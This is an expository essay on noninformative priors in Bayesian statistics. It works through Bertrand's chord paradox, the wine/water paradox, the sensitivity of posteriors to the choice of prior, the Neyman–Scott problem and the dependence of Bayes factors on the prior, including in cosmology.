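This matters less when the usual conventions lead to similar conclusions. In *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors*, Kamary and Robert (2014) accept that no objective prior represents ignorance, but defend using such priors because posteriors are often stable across them. In one example, they use the lengths of 200 Swiss banknotes to distinguish genuine notes from counterfeits. Their model gives the log odds as a constant plus a multiple of the length. The posterior means of the constant under a flat prior,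 the Jeffreys prior and a third standard choice were 236.4, 237.2 and 237.6 respectively. They differ by at most 1.2, while the posterior standard deviation is about 87.

The same example shows that a prior can look vague without being vague. Kamary and Robert also tried a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 25. Other statisticians had used this prior in a similar model, on the grounds that they had no information about the parameters. The posterior mean fell to 19.0, because the prior puts 237 more than nine standard deviations from its centre. Kass and Wasserman consider it dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters, but regard Jeffreys's rules as reasonable when it is relatively large.

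## Two test problems: random chords, and wine and water

Jaynes thought that critics gave up on the principle of indifference too early, because the wording of a problem often contains more information than they use. Two puzzles test this claim. Joseph Bertrand published one in 1889 about a chord drawn at random in a circle, and Richard von Mises published the other in 1928 about a mixture of wine and water. Neither puzzle includes data, so there is no sampling model from which to calculate Fisher information, and only the wording could fix a parameterisation.

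### Three answers for one chord

A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord is shorter than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. Later writers ask for the probability that it is longer. If the circle has radius 1, the triangle's side is √3. A chord whose midpoint is a distance r from the centre has length 2√(1 − r²), which is more than √3 exactly when r is below 1/2.

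We can draw a chord by starting from a point on the circle and choosing a direction. The angle between the chord and the tangent at that point can be anything from 0 to 180 degrees, and the chord is long if the angle is between 60 and 120. If all angles are equally probable, the answer is 1/3. We could also choose a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, through a point on the radius. If all points along the radius are equally probable, the answer is 1/2. Or we could choose the chord's midpoint. Long chords have their midpoints inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so if equal areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.

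All three methods treat every direction in the plane alike and differ only in how they distribute r. Choosing an angle makes arcsin r uniform, choosing a point on a radius makes r uniform, and choosing a midpoint makes r² uniform. The random chord therefore poses the same problem as the iron cube, with r in place of the side.

Counting chords in a finite set does not settle the answer. Churchill and Williams (2026), in *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*, replace the infinitely many chords with finite sets of evenly spaced ones. Joining every pair of 100 equally spaced points on the circle gives 4,950 chords, and exactly a third of them are long. Drawing 100 radii and putting chords across each at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 gives 9,900 chords, and 49.5 per cent are long. A third set, with midpoints on evenly spaced concentric circles, is supposed to give 1/4 but gives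 1/2 again. To get 1/4, the area enclosed would have to grow by equal steps from one circle to the next.

Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, rejects the answer 1/4 because all the diameters share one midpoint, so together they get probability zero, although they cover the whole disc. But r is exactly zero with probability zero under all three distributions, so this objection would also rule out the other two answers.

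### Jaynes's straws

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argued that the answer is 1/2. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, so if his question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on either. To work out what this implies, Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor, which he presumed did "no violence to the problem".

Take size first. Let G(t) be the probability that r is at most t times the radius of the circle. A straw that crosses the circle also crosses a smaller concentric circle, with *a* times the radius, with probability G(a). If it does, the probability that its distance from the centre is at most t times the smaller radius is G(at)/G(a). The two circles pose the same problem, so this must equal G(t):

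G(at) = G(a)G(t).

The solutions are G(t) = t^q for any positive q, and the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q. The usual distribution that gives 1/3 is not a solution, because its G is not a power of t. Straws that followed it on one circle would give 1/3 there but 0.48 on a concentric circle with half the radius. But q = 1 gives 1/2, q = 2 gives 1/4, and other values of q give every other probability between 0 and 1.

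Requiring the distribution to be the same wherever the circle is placed determines q. If we move the circle a distance b, a straw at distance r from the old centre is at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new one, where θ is the angle between the shift and the perpendicular from the old centre to the straw. For straws with the same θ, the shift changes every r by the same amount. The distribution can be the same for both circles only if it is uniform in r, so q = 1 and the answer is 1/2.

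Jaynes and Charles Tyler tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle 5 inches across. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten groups by length. The counts matched the predicted distribution, with an "embarrassingly low" value of chi-squared, the usual measure of misfit. The answers 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 predict about 64, 43 and 32 long chords in 128 tosses, and these numbers would typically vary by only five or six by chance, so there were enough tosses to distinguish the three answers.

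Jaynes also explained why the prediction should succeed. Straws that follow any other distribution must produce different results on different circles, and someone who cannot reliably hit a 5-inch circle lacks the skill to produce those differences consistently.

### Darts, spinners and falling sticks

Shackel objects that Jaynes answered a narrower question than Bertrand's. Jaynes's argument about position pairs a chord in one circle with the chord that the same infinite line makes in another. This pairing is right for straws, but Bertrand's question doesn't involve lines that cross several circles. In the translation that Shackel and Darrell Rowbottom use, the question begins "We trace at random a chord in a circle".

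Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the symmetries Jaynes used. For one of them, suppose we throw darts at the floor, each with a straw attached, and turn each straw until its dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If we move the circle, the dart stays where it landed and the chord changes, whereas in Jaynes's experiment the straw stays in place and the midpoint changes. Invariance under shifts now requires the darts to have the same density at every point of the floor, which gives the answer 1/4.

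To get the answer 1/3, Drory stands a pointed stick upright on the edge of the circle and lets it fall. Only shifts that keep the stick's point on the edge make sense here. Such a shift adds a constant to the angle between the stick and the diameter through that point, so the angle must be uniformly distributed. In 700 trials, the stick fell across the circle 363 times and made 123 long chords, a proportion of 0.339. Jaynes's answer predicts about 181 long chords.

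Both experiments came out as predicted because each prediction used the symmetry of that experiment's procedure. "The position of the circle does not matter" therefore becomes a single requirement only after we decide whether a random chord comes from a random line, a random midpoint or a random direction at a point on the edge.

A defender of Jaynes could reply that a chord is part of a line, so lines are the natural choice. *Yet Another Paradox Paper* similarly argues that an unspecified "at random" in geometry normally refers to the canonical measure on the surrounding space. For lines in the plane, the measure uniform in distance and direction is the only one, up to a constant factor, that all shifts and rotations leave unchanged. This is a good reason to answer 1/2 if the surrounding space consists of lines. But area is unique in the same way for points in the plane, and so is arc length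 for points on a circle under rotation.

Read most strictly, Bertrand's wording allows only symmetries of the one circle he mentions. Rotating that circle changes a chord's direction but not its length. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) concludes that the principle of indifference requires only rotational symmetry, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is then consistent with the principle.

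Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, accepts that Bertrand's question has many answers and says that it was vague, since each clear version has one consistent answer. Shackel replies that we can sensibly ask about random choice in general, and repeats van Fraassen's objection that the principle of indifference was meant to fill the gaps in a vague question.

### Averaging over every method

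If we do not know how someone chose the chord, perhaps we should be indifferent between all the methods. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, tried this by averaging over them. They divided the range of positions into n equal cells and considered every distribution that is uniform over some of the cells and zero in the rest. With two cells there are three such distributions: all the probability in the left cell, all in the right cell, or half in each. Their average gives each cell probability 1/2. The average is uniform for any number of cells.

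Shackel argued in 2007 that such averages lead to a regress. To average over distributions we must first weight them, but no weighting is the natural one, and being indifferent between weightings raises the same question again. After Shackel repeated the criticism in a 2024 book, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) replied in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* that the choice of weighting mostly does not matter. Any weighting that treats equal cells alike gives each of them the same average probability, so all such weightings lead to the same answer and the regress does not arise.

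That is a good reply to the regress, but we still have to decide which cells are equal. Cells of equal width in r give 1/2, and rings of equal area give 1/4. Sassoli de Bianchi concedes this and proves that we can't avoid the choice. No distribution stays the same both when we rearrange cells of equal width and when we stretch some and compress others, just as no prior keeps its form under every change of parameter. A notion of size therefore has to come from outside the set of all distributions. Sassoli de Bianchi takes it from the object thrown, but Bertrand's question doesn't specify one. A stick gives 1/2, two pebbles on the circumference give 1/3, and one pebble inside the circle gives 1/4.

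### Maximising entropy over chords

Jaynes's 1973 paper discusses maximum entropy but does not calculate the entropy of any distribution of chords. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, examine what happens if we try. Their starting point is that the set of chords has no measure of its own. A set of points on a line has a length and a set of points in a disc has an area, but a chord is itself a set of points, and geometry does not determine the size of a collection of such sets. We have to represent each chord by something else, such as a distance or a midpoint, and use the length or area of the resulting set. Depending on the representation we choose, long chords can have any probability from 0 to 1.

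For entropy to give one answer, Shackel and Rowbottom require four things:

1. There is a correct formula for entropy, and it applies to chords.
2. Each probability distribution over the chords has only one entropy.
3. We can identify at least one distribution with the greatest entropy.
4. If several distributions share the greatest entropy, they agree about the probability of a long chord.

They are willing to grant the formula, which is usually differential entropy, and the assumption that it gives each distribution a single value. A distribution could have two entropies if it assigned probabilities to too few events. For example, on a range from 0 to 2, a density of 1/2 everywhere and a density of 1 between 0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere both give each half of the range probability 1/2, but their entropies are ln 2 and 0. This cannot happen if we assign probabilities to all intervals, because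 these determine the density almost everywhere.

They argue that we probably cannot identify a maximum, because many entropy integrals have no exact solution and we cannot evaluate infinitely many of them numerically. They admit that this is not conclusive. It is the weakest part of their case, because once we have fixed a measure, a Lagrange multiplier calculation finds the maximum without working out the entropy of any alternative.

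Their main argument is that the maximum entropy is infinite and that many distributions have it. Suppose we describe chords by x = r/(1 − r), which runs from zero to infinity as a chord moves from the centre to the edge. A density proportional to 1/(x ln²x) for large x has a finite total probability but infinite entropy. We can give such a tail a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 and put the rest on long chords. The entropy is infinite in both cases, but the probability of a long chord is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

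The distributions with infinite entropy cannot all agree on the probabilities of different chord lengths. If one of them gives long chords a probability above 1/2, we can exchange the labels of long and short chords and get another that gives them a probability below 1/2. They could therefore agree only on 1/2. The same argument applies to chords shorter than half the triangle's side, and to chords between half the side and the whole side, so each of these groups would also have to get probability 1/2. Together these two groups make up all the chords that are not long, so the probability that a chord is not long would be both 1/2 and 1. Shackel and Rowbottom call this a revenge paradox.

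In the revenge paradox, distributions with infinite entropy give different probabilities, which brings back Bertrand's original problem. Shackel and Rowbottom see no principled way to exclude these distributions, since that would mean preferring ones with less entropy. Even if we excluded them, the distributions uniform in angle and in distance would both count as having maximum entropy, and they give probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2.

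All of this depends on letting the measure vary with the distribution. If the reference measure is fixed and its total is 1, entropy is greatest only when the distribution equals that measure. Shackel and Rowbottom have therefore refuted the hope that entropy would choose the measure for the chords. Their argument still allows entropy to be used by someone who already has a measure, such as someone who knows that the chords come from tossed straws.

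### Why length?

Chechile (2023), in *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, claims that entropy does solve the problem, provided we apply it to the right quantity, which the paper calls the primary variate. If this is the length of the chord, which runs from 0 to 2, maximum entropy makes it uniform. The probability that it is above √3 is then

(2 − √3)/2 = 1 − √3/2 ≈ 0.13.

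According to Chechile, Bertrand's own answers came from methods of sampling that are not purely random.

Choosing a uniform prior on length because Bertrand asked about length would make the answer depend on how the question is worded. A chord is longer than the triangle's side exactly when the shorter arc it cuts off is more than 120 degrees, so we could ask about the arc instead. A uniform prior on the arc from 0 to 180 degrees gives 1/3. We could also ask whether the square of the length is more than 3, and a uniform prior on the square gives 1/4.

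Uniform lengths also imply an odd arrangement of chords. Half of them are shorter than the radius, and these all have midpoints in the outer 13 per cent of the distance from centre to edge. We can extend the chords into lines and look at a concentric circle half the size, as in Jaynes's argument about scale:

| Uniform quantity | Chance of a long chord | Chance on the smaller circle, for lines that cross it |
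|---|---|---|
| Angle with the tangent | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Distance from the centre | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area, for the midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Length | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Making chord lengths uniform in both circles is contradictory if the same lines produce both sets of chords. Chechile can reply, as Shackel does to Jaynes, that Bertrand mentioned only one circle. That removes an objection to making length uniform, but it gives no reason to choose length over the arc.

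### Wine and water

In von Mises's puzzle, we know only the limits of the ratio between wine and water. His own mixture contained between one and two parts of water to one of wine, but recent writers use Jeffrey Mikkelson's version, in which the ratio of wine to water, w, lies between 1/3 and 3. The problem is to find the probability that w is at most 2.

If w is uniform, the probability that w is at most 2 is (2 − 1/3)/(3 − 1/3) = 0.625. The ratio of water to wine, 1/w, also lies between 1/3 and 3, and w is at most 2 when 1/w is at least 1/2. If 1/w is uniform instead, the probability is (3 − 1/2)/(3 − 1/3) = 0.9375. The fraction of the mixture that is wine runs from 1/4 to 3/4 and equals 2/3 when w = 2, so a uniform prior on it gives 5/6. A uniform prior on the logarithm of w gives ln 6/ln 9.

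| Uniform quantity | Chance that w is at most 2 | Chance of more wine than water |
|---|---|---|
| Wine/water | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Water/wine | 0.9375 | 0.25 |
| Fraction of wine | 0.833 | 0.50 |
| Log of the ratio | 0.815 | 0.50 |

Here the wording does contain a symmetry. Exchanging the words "wine" and "water" leaves the description of the mixture unchanged, so we have no reason to expect more of one than of the other. That rules out a uniform prior on either ratio. Uniform priors on the fraction of wine and on the logarithm of the ratio both respect the symmetry, but they give different probabilities, 0.833 and 0.815.

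Many other priors pass it too. The exchange requires only that w is below 1 with probability 1/2. The probability that w is at most 2 is therefore 1/2 plus the probability we give to values between 1 and 2, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Michael Deakin concluded that the puzzle allows any answer from 1/2 to 1. Mikkelson had argued for 0.833. Marc Burock got 0.764 by considering the ratio and its inverse together. Another symmetrical method gives the same figure: we plot 1/w against w and give equal probability to equal lengths of the curve.

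A further symmetry would favour the logarithm. Suppose the mixture contains syrup instead of wine, with syrup a third denser than water. Measuring by mass instead of volume multiplies the ratio of syrup to water by 4/3. As with a scale parameter, a prior uniform in the logarithm of the ratio stays uniform, so the answer is still 0.815, whereas a uniform prior for the fraction gives 0.852 by mass and 0.833 by volume. This would be a good argument for the logarithm if the problem left open how we measure each liquid. But someone who fills a litre jug partly with wine, stopping at random, and tops it up with water has a good reason to make the fraction by volume uniform.

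Jaynes did not claim to have solved this puzzle. He suggested that it might be "overdetermined", meaning that its statement leaves so much open that no prior could satisfy all the resulting symmetries. *Probabilities as Measures of Information* takes the practical view that von Mises should have said what he measured. It uses the fractions of wine and water, and says that this does not solve the problem as von Mises stated it.

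### Adding Benford's law

Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, try to supply the missing information from Benford's law, the observation that small leading digits are more common than large ones in many collections of numbers. In base 10, the leading digit is N with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/N), which is 30 per cent for 1 and under 5 per cent for 9.

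They multiply the ratio by 3, so that x = 3w runs between the whole numbers 1 and 9, and assume a density proportional to e^(−λx). They then choose λ so that the densities at the two ends are in the same proportion as Benford's probabilities for 1 and 9:

e^(8λ) = ln(1 + 1/1) / ln(1 + 1/9) = 6.58, and therefore λ = 0.235.

The probability that w is at most 2, or x at most 6, comes out as 0.816. They say the method gives an equivalent solution when we start from water/wine, with a median of 1.114 in both cases.

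That cannot be right for a single distribution, because if w has a median of 1.114, then 1/w has a median of 1/1.114, or 0.898. When we apply the method to water/wine, the probability of the same event is 0.869 instead of 0.816. So the method's answer changes when we swap wine and water, which does not happen with a uniform prior for the fraction or the logarithm. The answer also depends on how we clear the fractions. If we multiply the ratio by 6, so that x runs from 2 to 18, the probability is 0.826, and it approaches 0.840 as the multiplier grows.

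The exponential density causes the first failure. Maximum entropy gives a density of the form e^(−λx) when the reference measure is uniform in x and we know the average of x. The problem gives no average, and a measure uniform in x is uniform in the ratio of wine to water. Parker and Jeynes therefore chose a parameterisation before they introduced Benford's law. They object to a uniform prior because its λ is zero, which in thermodynamics would mean an infinite temperature. But λ multiplies an energy in thermodynamics and a ratio of volumes in this problem, so λ = 0 does not imply an infinite temperature here.

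Benford's law could be prior information if we had reason, such as records of many glasses, to think that it describes mixtures like this one. Parker and Jeynes instead expect it to hold almost everywhere, as a consequence of the second law of thermodynamics. Even if it did hold for large collections of numbers, we would need a further reason to apply it to one ratio that we already know is between 1/3 and 3. They also use the probability for the digit 9, which belongs to numbers from 9 to 10, to set the density at the endpoint of their range.

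In effect, they use the law to choose a measure. A quantity with a uniform logarithm has leading digit N with probability log₁₀(N + 1) − log₁₀ N, which is Benford's formula. A referee's comment on *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox* made a similar connection, suggesting that the law must follow from logarithmically distributed probabilities. If we apply this measure over the whole range instead of only at its ends, the exponential disappears and the logarithm of the ratio is uniform. The answer is then 0.815 whether we start from wine/water or water/wine, and multiplying the ratio by a constant doesn't change it.

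## How much the choice changes the conclusions

Bertrand's chord and von Mises's mixture are problems without data. When there are data, people who start from different priors often reach similar conclusions. After a thousand trials, for example, the choice of prior hardly affects the estimate of a single unknown probability. But the choice still matters in some models with many parameters, and when we compare one model with another.

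### One chance, three priors

Suppose a new drug gives each patient a headache with unknown chance θ. The sampling model is the same as for coin tosses. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) lists three "plausible" non-informative priors for this model: Laplace's prior, which is uniform in θ; the Jeffreys prior, which is uniform in arcsin√θ; and the prior Jaynes derived, usually called the Haldane prior, which is uniform in the log odds.

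The posteriors in Wolpert's notes show that each prior works like a number c of imaginary patients with headaches and the same number without. The number c is 1 for the uniform prior, ½ for the Jeffreys prior and 0 for the log-odds prior. After r headaches in n patients, the posterior mean is (r + c)/(n + 2c):

| Headaches | Uniform in θ | Uniform in arcsin√θ | Uniform in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
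| 0 in 10 | 0.083 | 0.045 | no proper posterior |
| 3 in 10 | 0.333 | 0.318 | 0.300 |
| 300 in 1,000 | 0.3004 | 0.3002 | 0.3000 |

The top row matters most to anyone deciding whether the drug is safe. They will want an upper limit that θ stays below with 95 per cent probability. With the uniform prior, the posterior after no headaches in ten patients is 11(1 − θ)¹⁰, so θ exceeds b with probability (1 − b)¹¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives b = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) = 0.238, which agrees with the general formula in *The Bayesian Way* (2025). The Jeffreys prior gives a limit of 0.171, and the log-odds prior gives none.

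We can approximate the log-odds prior by making c very small instead of zero, which makes the posterior proper. The upper limit is then 0.00035 with c = 0.01 and about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ with c = 0.001. Data from ten patients cannot justify that much confidence in a drug, so nearly all of it comes from the prior.

Adding more patients does not fully remove the disagreement if none of them gets a headache. After 1,000 such patients, the upper limits are 0.0030 with the uniform prior and 0.0019 with the Jeffreys prior. The absolute difference is now tiny, but the ratio between the limits has risen from 1.4 to 1.6. For rare events, how much the choice of prior matters depends more on the number of events observed than on the number of patients.

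### Why the differences usually shrink

The logarithm of the posterior is the log prior plus the log likelihood, up to a constant. Every observation adds a term to the log likelihood, while the log prior stays as it was. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, gives an expansion that shows how fast the prior loses its influence. Compared with a uniform prior, a prior f moves the posterior mean by about

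f′(θ) / [n I(θ) f(θ)],

where I(θ) is the Fisher information from one observation and we take everything at the best-fitting θ. The standard deviation of the posterior is about 1/√(nI(θ)). The shift falls as 1/n and the uncertainty only as 1/√n, so the prior's effect becomes small compared with what we still don't know.

With 3 headaches in 10 patients, the uniform and log-odds priors give posterior means that differ by 0.033, about a quarter of the posterior standard deviation. With 300 in 1,000, the difference is 0.0004, or one thirty-sixth of a standard deviation. *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics* (2018) proves upper and lower bounds of order 1/n on the distance between posteriors of this kind.

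This reasoning needs a prior that stays fixed as data arrive, and a fixed set of parameters that the new data help to measure.

### Two measurements of each mean

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published a problem in 1948 in which each new batch of data adds a new parameter. Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate the variance σ² of a balance's errors, and weighs each of n stones twice on it. Each stone has its own unknown weight μᵢ, and the errors are normal with the same variance σ² for every stone.

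Let s² be the sum of the squared deviations of all the weighings from the average for their stone. Two weighings that differ by d contribute d²/2, which has an expected value of σ². So s²/n approaches the true variance as the number of stones grows. The likelihood is proportional to

σ^(−2n) exp{−[s² + 2Σ(x̄ᵢ − μᵢ)²]/(2σ²)},

where x̄ᵢ is the average for stone i. Integrating over one unknown weight multiplies this by a constant times σ. Integrating over all of them leaves

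σ^(−n) exp[−s²/(2σ²)].

Under Jeffreys's general rule, each weight contributes a factor of 1/σ and σ contributes one more, so the prior is σ^(−(n+1)). The posterior for σ is then proportional to σ^(−(2n+1)) exp[−s²/(2σ²)], and the posterior mean of the variance is

s²/(2n − 2).

This approaches half the true variance. With the prior 1/σ, the posterior is proportional to σ^(−(n+1)) exp[−s²/(2σ²)] and the mean is

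s²/(n − 2),

which approaches the true variance. These are the two results that Kass and Wasserman report. The following table gives the posterior mean and standard deviation of the variance when its true value is 1 and s² equals its expected value, n:

| Stones | Jeffreys's general rule | Prior 1/σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.505 ± 0.051 | 1.02 ± 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 ± 0.016 | 1.002 ± 0.045 |

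After 1,000 stones, the general rule puts the true variance more than 30 standard deviations from the posterior mean. More data have made us more certain of a wrong answer because this prior gains a factor of 1/σ with every stone, so its logarithm grows as fast as the log likelihood.

Weighing each stone more often would reduce the error. Ghosh shows that with k weighings per stone, the estimate under the general rule converges to (k − 1)/k of the true variance, or 90 per cent for ten weighings. The maximum-likelihood estimate has the same limit.

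The failure counts against applying the general rule mechanically more than against Jeffreys, whose modified rule gives 1/σ here. Bernardo's method also gives 1/σ when σ is the parameter of interest. Kass and Wasserman mention that one can also avoid the failure by treating the weights as draws from a common distribution and applying the rule to its parameters.

Even a uniform prior for means, the least disputed of these priors, can mislead when there are many means. Kass and Wasserman describe an example that Bradley Efron used. We measure each of n unknown means once, with normal errors of variance 1, and want the sum of the squared means. Suppose there are 100 means, all equal to 1, so the true sum is 100. The errors add about 1 to each squared measurement, so the squared measurements sum to about 200. Subtracting 100 would correct for this, but the uniform prior adds another 100 because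 the posterior for each mean has variance 1. The posterior mean of the sum is about 300, with a standard deviation of 32. A proper normal prior with an enormous variance gives almost the same result.

The same posterior is sensible about each mean separately, so whether the prior dominates the data can depend on which function of the parameters we estimate. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) finds something similar for selection bias. Data quickly outweigh an extremely diffuse prior on one normal mean. But in a regression with many variables, a standard prior on the coefficients implies a highly informative prior on the amount of selection bias, and the resulting error can persist in large samples.

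### Parameters the data can barely measure

The decay model of Abbott and Machta, in which the Jeffreys prior pulled the posterior more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit, has a fixed number of parameters. Its difficulty is that the data say almost nothing about most of them. A radioactive source contains d elements in equal amounts, with unknown decay rates k₁ to k_d. The predicted count rate at time t is

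y(t) = (e^(−k₁t) + … + e^(−k_d t))/d.

Abbott and Machta observed this at 26 times between 1 and 5, with normal errors of standard deviation 0.1, and analysed the same data with different values of d. With three rates instead of 26, the Jeffreys posterior fitted the data reasonably well.

A sum of decaying exponentials is a smooth curve, and noisy data reveal only a few of its features. Under the prior that maximises the information from the actual data, the information gained was essentially the same for any number of rates above three. But under the Jeffreys prior with 26 rates, the expected information was less than the one bit gained from a fair coin toss.

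A formula in the paper's appendix helps explain this. Suppose we observe at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, with as many times as rates, and describe each rate k by e^(−k), the fraction that survives one unit of time. The Jeffreys density is then proportional to the product of the differences between all pairs of fractions. For 26 rates there are 325 pairs, so halving every difference divides the density by 2³²⁵, or about 10⁹⁸. The prior therefore strongly favours widely spread rates, although we can hardly tell from the data whether the rates are widely spread.

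Abbott and Machta also scored priors by comparing, for each set of rates, the probability of the data those rates produce with the probability of the same data under the prior. The Jeffreys prior's worst score exceeded 500 bits, which means the data are typically more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times less probable under the prior than under the rates that produced them. For two models of enzyme reactions, the worst scores were about 14 bits with three rate constants and 28 bits with eight. A simple log-normal prior on each decay rate did better than the Jeffreys prior when there were many rates, though it also got worse as their number increased.

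Enough data would eventually overcome the effect of the prior, but repeating an experiment M times increases distances measured in standard deviations only by a factor of √M. According to Abbott and Machta, scientific models commonly have directions in parameter space that are 10⁻¹⁰ times as important as the main one, and compensating for that factor would take 10²⁰ repetitions.

The Jeffreys prior can also correct a bias of this kind. In *Alleviating prior dependencies for DESI DR1 clustering fits through reparameterization*, Bonici, Paradiso and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a map of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument. Their model contains many poorly measured parameters that describe how galaxies trace matter. With the usual uniform and normal priors on these parameters, the estimates of the expansion rate and of dark energy lay several standard deviations from the best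 fit. With a Jeffreys prior on them, the 68 per cent regions included the best fit. But the Jeffreys prior left overly broad tails for the density of dark matter, so Bonici and colleagues prefer to multiply it by the usual normal priors.

Integrating over a nuisance parameter favours universes in which a wide range of its values fits the data. The Jeffreys prior helps because its density is lower where that range is wider, and for parameters that enter the predictions linearly the two effects cancel exactly. But the same cancellation happens with the stones. Integrating over each weight gives a factor of σ, the general rule cancels it, and the posterior settles near the best fit, which is wrong by a factor of two. A posterior centred on the best fit is therefore reassuring only if we have another reason to trust the best fit. Bonici and colleagues have one, because their results also agree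 with an analysis that takes its priors from models of how galaxies occupy clumps of dark matter.

### Comparing models

Suppose a coin lands heads 5,150 times in 10,000 tosses. We want to know whether it is fair or has some other, unknown chance of heads. The Bayes factor compares the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data. For the unknown chance, this is the likelihood averaged over the prior. With this many tosses, it is approximately

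(likelihood at the best fit) × f(best fit) × √(2π) × (posterior standard deviation).

When we estimate θ, the height of the prior at the best fit appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. It doesn't cancel when we compare a fair coin with a coin whose θ is unknown, because the fair-coin hypothesis has no matching factor.

| Prior for the unknown chance | Posterior mean of θ | Bayes factor, unknown chance against fair coin |
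|---|---|---|
| Uniform in θ | 0.5150 | 1.13 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5150 | 0.72 |
| Uniform in log odds, odds from 1/1,000 to 1,000 | 0.5150 | 0.33 |
| Uniform in log odds, odds from 1/1,000,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.5150 | 0.16 |

The results for θ are the same to four decimal places under all four priors, but whether the data favour a fair coin depends on the prior. Near θ = ½, the uniform prior density is π/2 (about 1.6) times the Jeffreys density, and their Bayes factors differ by the same ratio whether there are ten thousand tosses or a million. If the coin is biased, the likelihood ratio will eventually become so large that a factor of 1.6 or even 7 does not change the conclusion, but in close cases such a factor can decide it.

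Widening the range for the odds, in an attempt to assume as little as possible about θ, can make the Bayes factor as small as we like, which favours the simpler hypothesis that the coin is fair. If we remove the limits on the range, the prior has no definite height, so the Bayes factor has no definite value. This is a form of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, which *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) describes as an extreme bias that a very diffuse prior introduces in favour of the simpler hypothesis.

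Jeffreys knew that testing was different from estimation, and Kass and Wasserman report that he did not use his estimation rules for the parameter under test. He used a uniform prior for a probability and a Cauchy prior for the mean of a normal distribution. Kass and Wasserman consider it reasonable to use a normal prior that carries as much information as a single observation. All these choices give a definite Bayes factor, but they are further conventions.

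The same problem arises with real data in cosmology. *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (Layton, Hall and Robertson, 2026) compares a model with constant dark energy to one in which dark energy changes over time, which has two extra parameters. With data from galaxy distances, the cosmic microwave background and a catalogue of supernovae, the estimates of these parameters were almost the same under the uniform and Jeffreys priors. But switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior changed the logarithm of the Bayes factor from +3.65 to −5.52, or from about 38 to 1 in favour of evolving dark energy to about 250 to 1 against it. Across all the combinations of data in the paper, changing the prior moved this logarithm by 9 to 13, while switching between supernova catalogues under the uniform prior moved it by at most 4.7.

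The Jeffreys prior gives most weight to universes in which dark energy behaves almost like matter, since these would look very different from ours. The data exclude them, so the prior is low where the model fits well. Layton and colleagues regard the Jeffreys prior as less subjective than a uniform prior, because narrowing the allowed range of the two parameters changed the log evidence by at most 0.1, compared with 1.36 for the uniform prior. This is an advantage, but it doesn't explain why more detectable universes should be more probable. Layton and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out evolving dark energy, and conclude that anyone reporting the Bayesian evidence for it should also state the prior.

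### What good performance can show

Kass and Wasserman observe that statisticians now rarely defend a prior as truly non-informative and instead compare how well different priors work. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) does this for the three priors for a chance, choosing between them by their effect on the final result. Such comparisons can show that a prior is unsuitable for a particular purpose. For example, anyone who wants to estimate the variance of the balance has a decisive reason not to use σ^(−(n+1)), whatever they think about how to represent ignorance.

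How the priors rank by performance, however, depends on the true headache rate, which is what we are trying to estimate. The following table gives the root-mean-square error of the posterior mean over repeated trials of ten patients. For the log-odds prior, the table uses the observed frequency as the estimate, even when the posterior is improper. The last column adds a prior equivalent to having already seen 30 headaches in 100 patients.

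| True chance | Uniform in θ | Jeffreys | Uniform in log odds | 30 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.227 |
| 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.013 |
| 0.50 | 0.132 | 0.144 | 0.158 | 0.182 |

The log-odds prior is the best of the three non-informative priors if headaches are rare and the worst if they are common. To choose among them by average error, we would have to decide how much weight to give each possible value of θ, which amounts to choosing a prior for θ.

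When the true chance is 0.30, the prior based on 100 earlier patients has about a tenth of the error of any of the others, because it contains a lot of correct information about the drug. A small error therefore cannot be evidence that a prior expresses ignorance.
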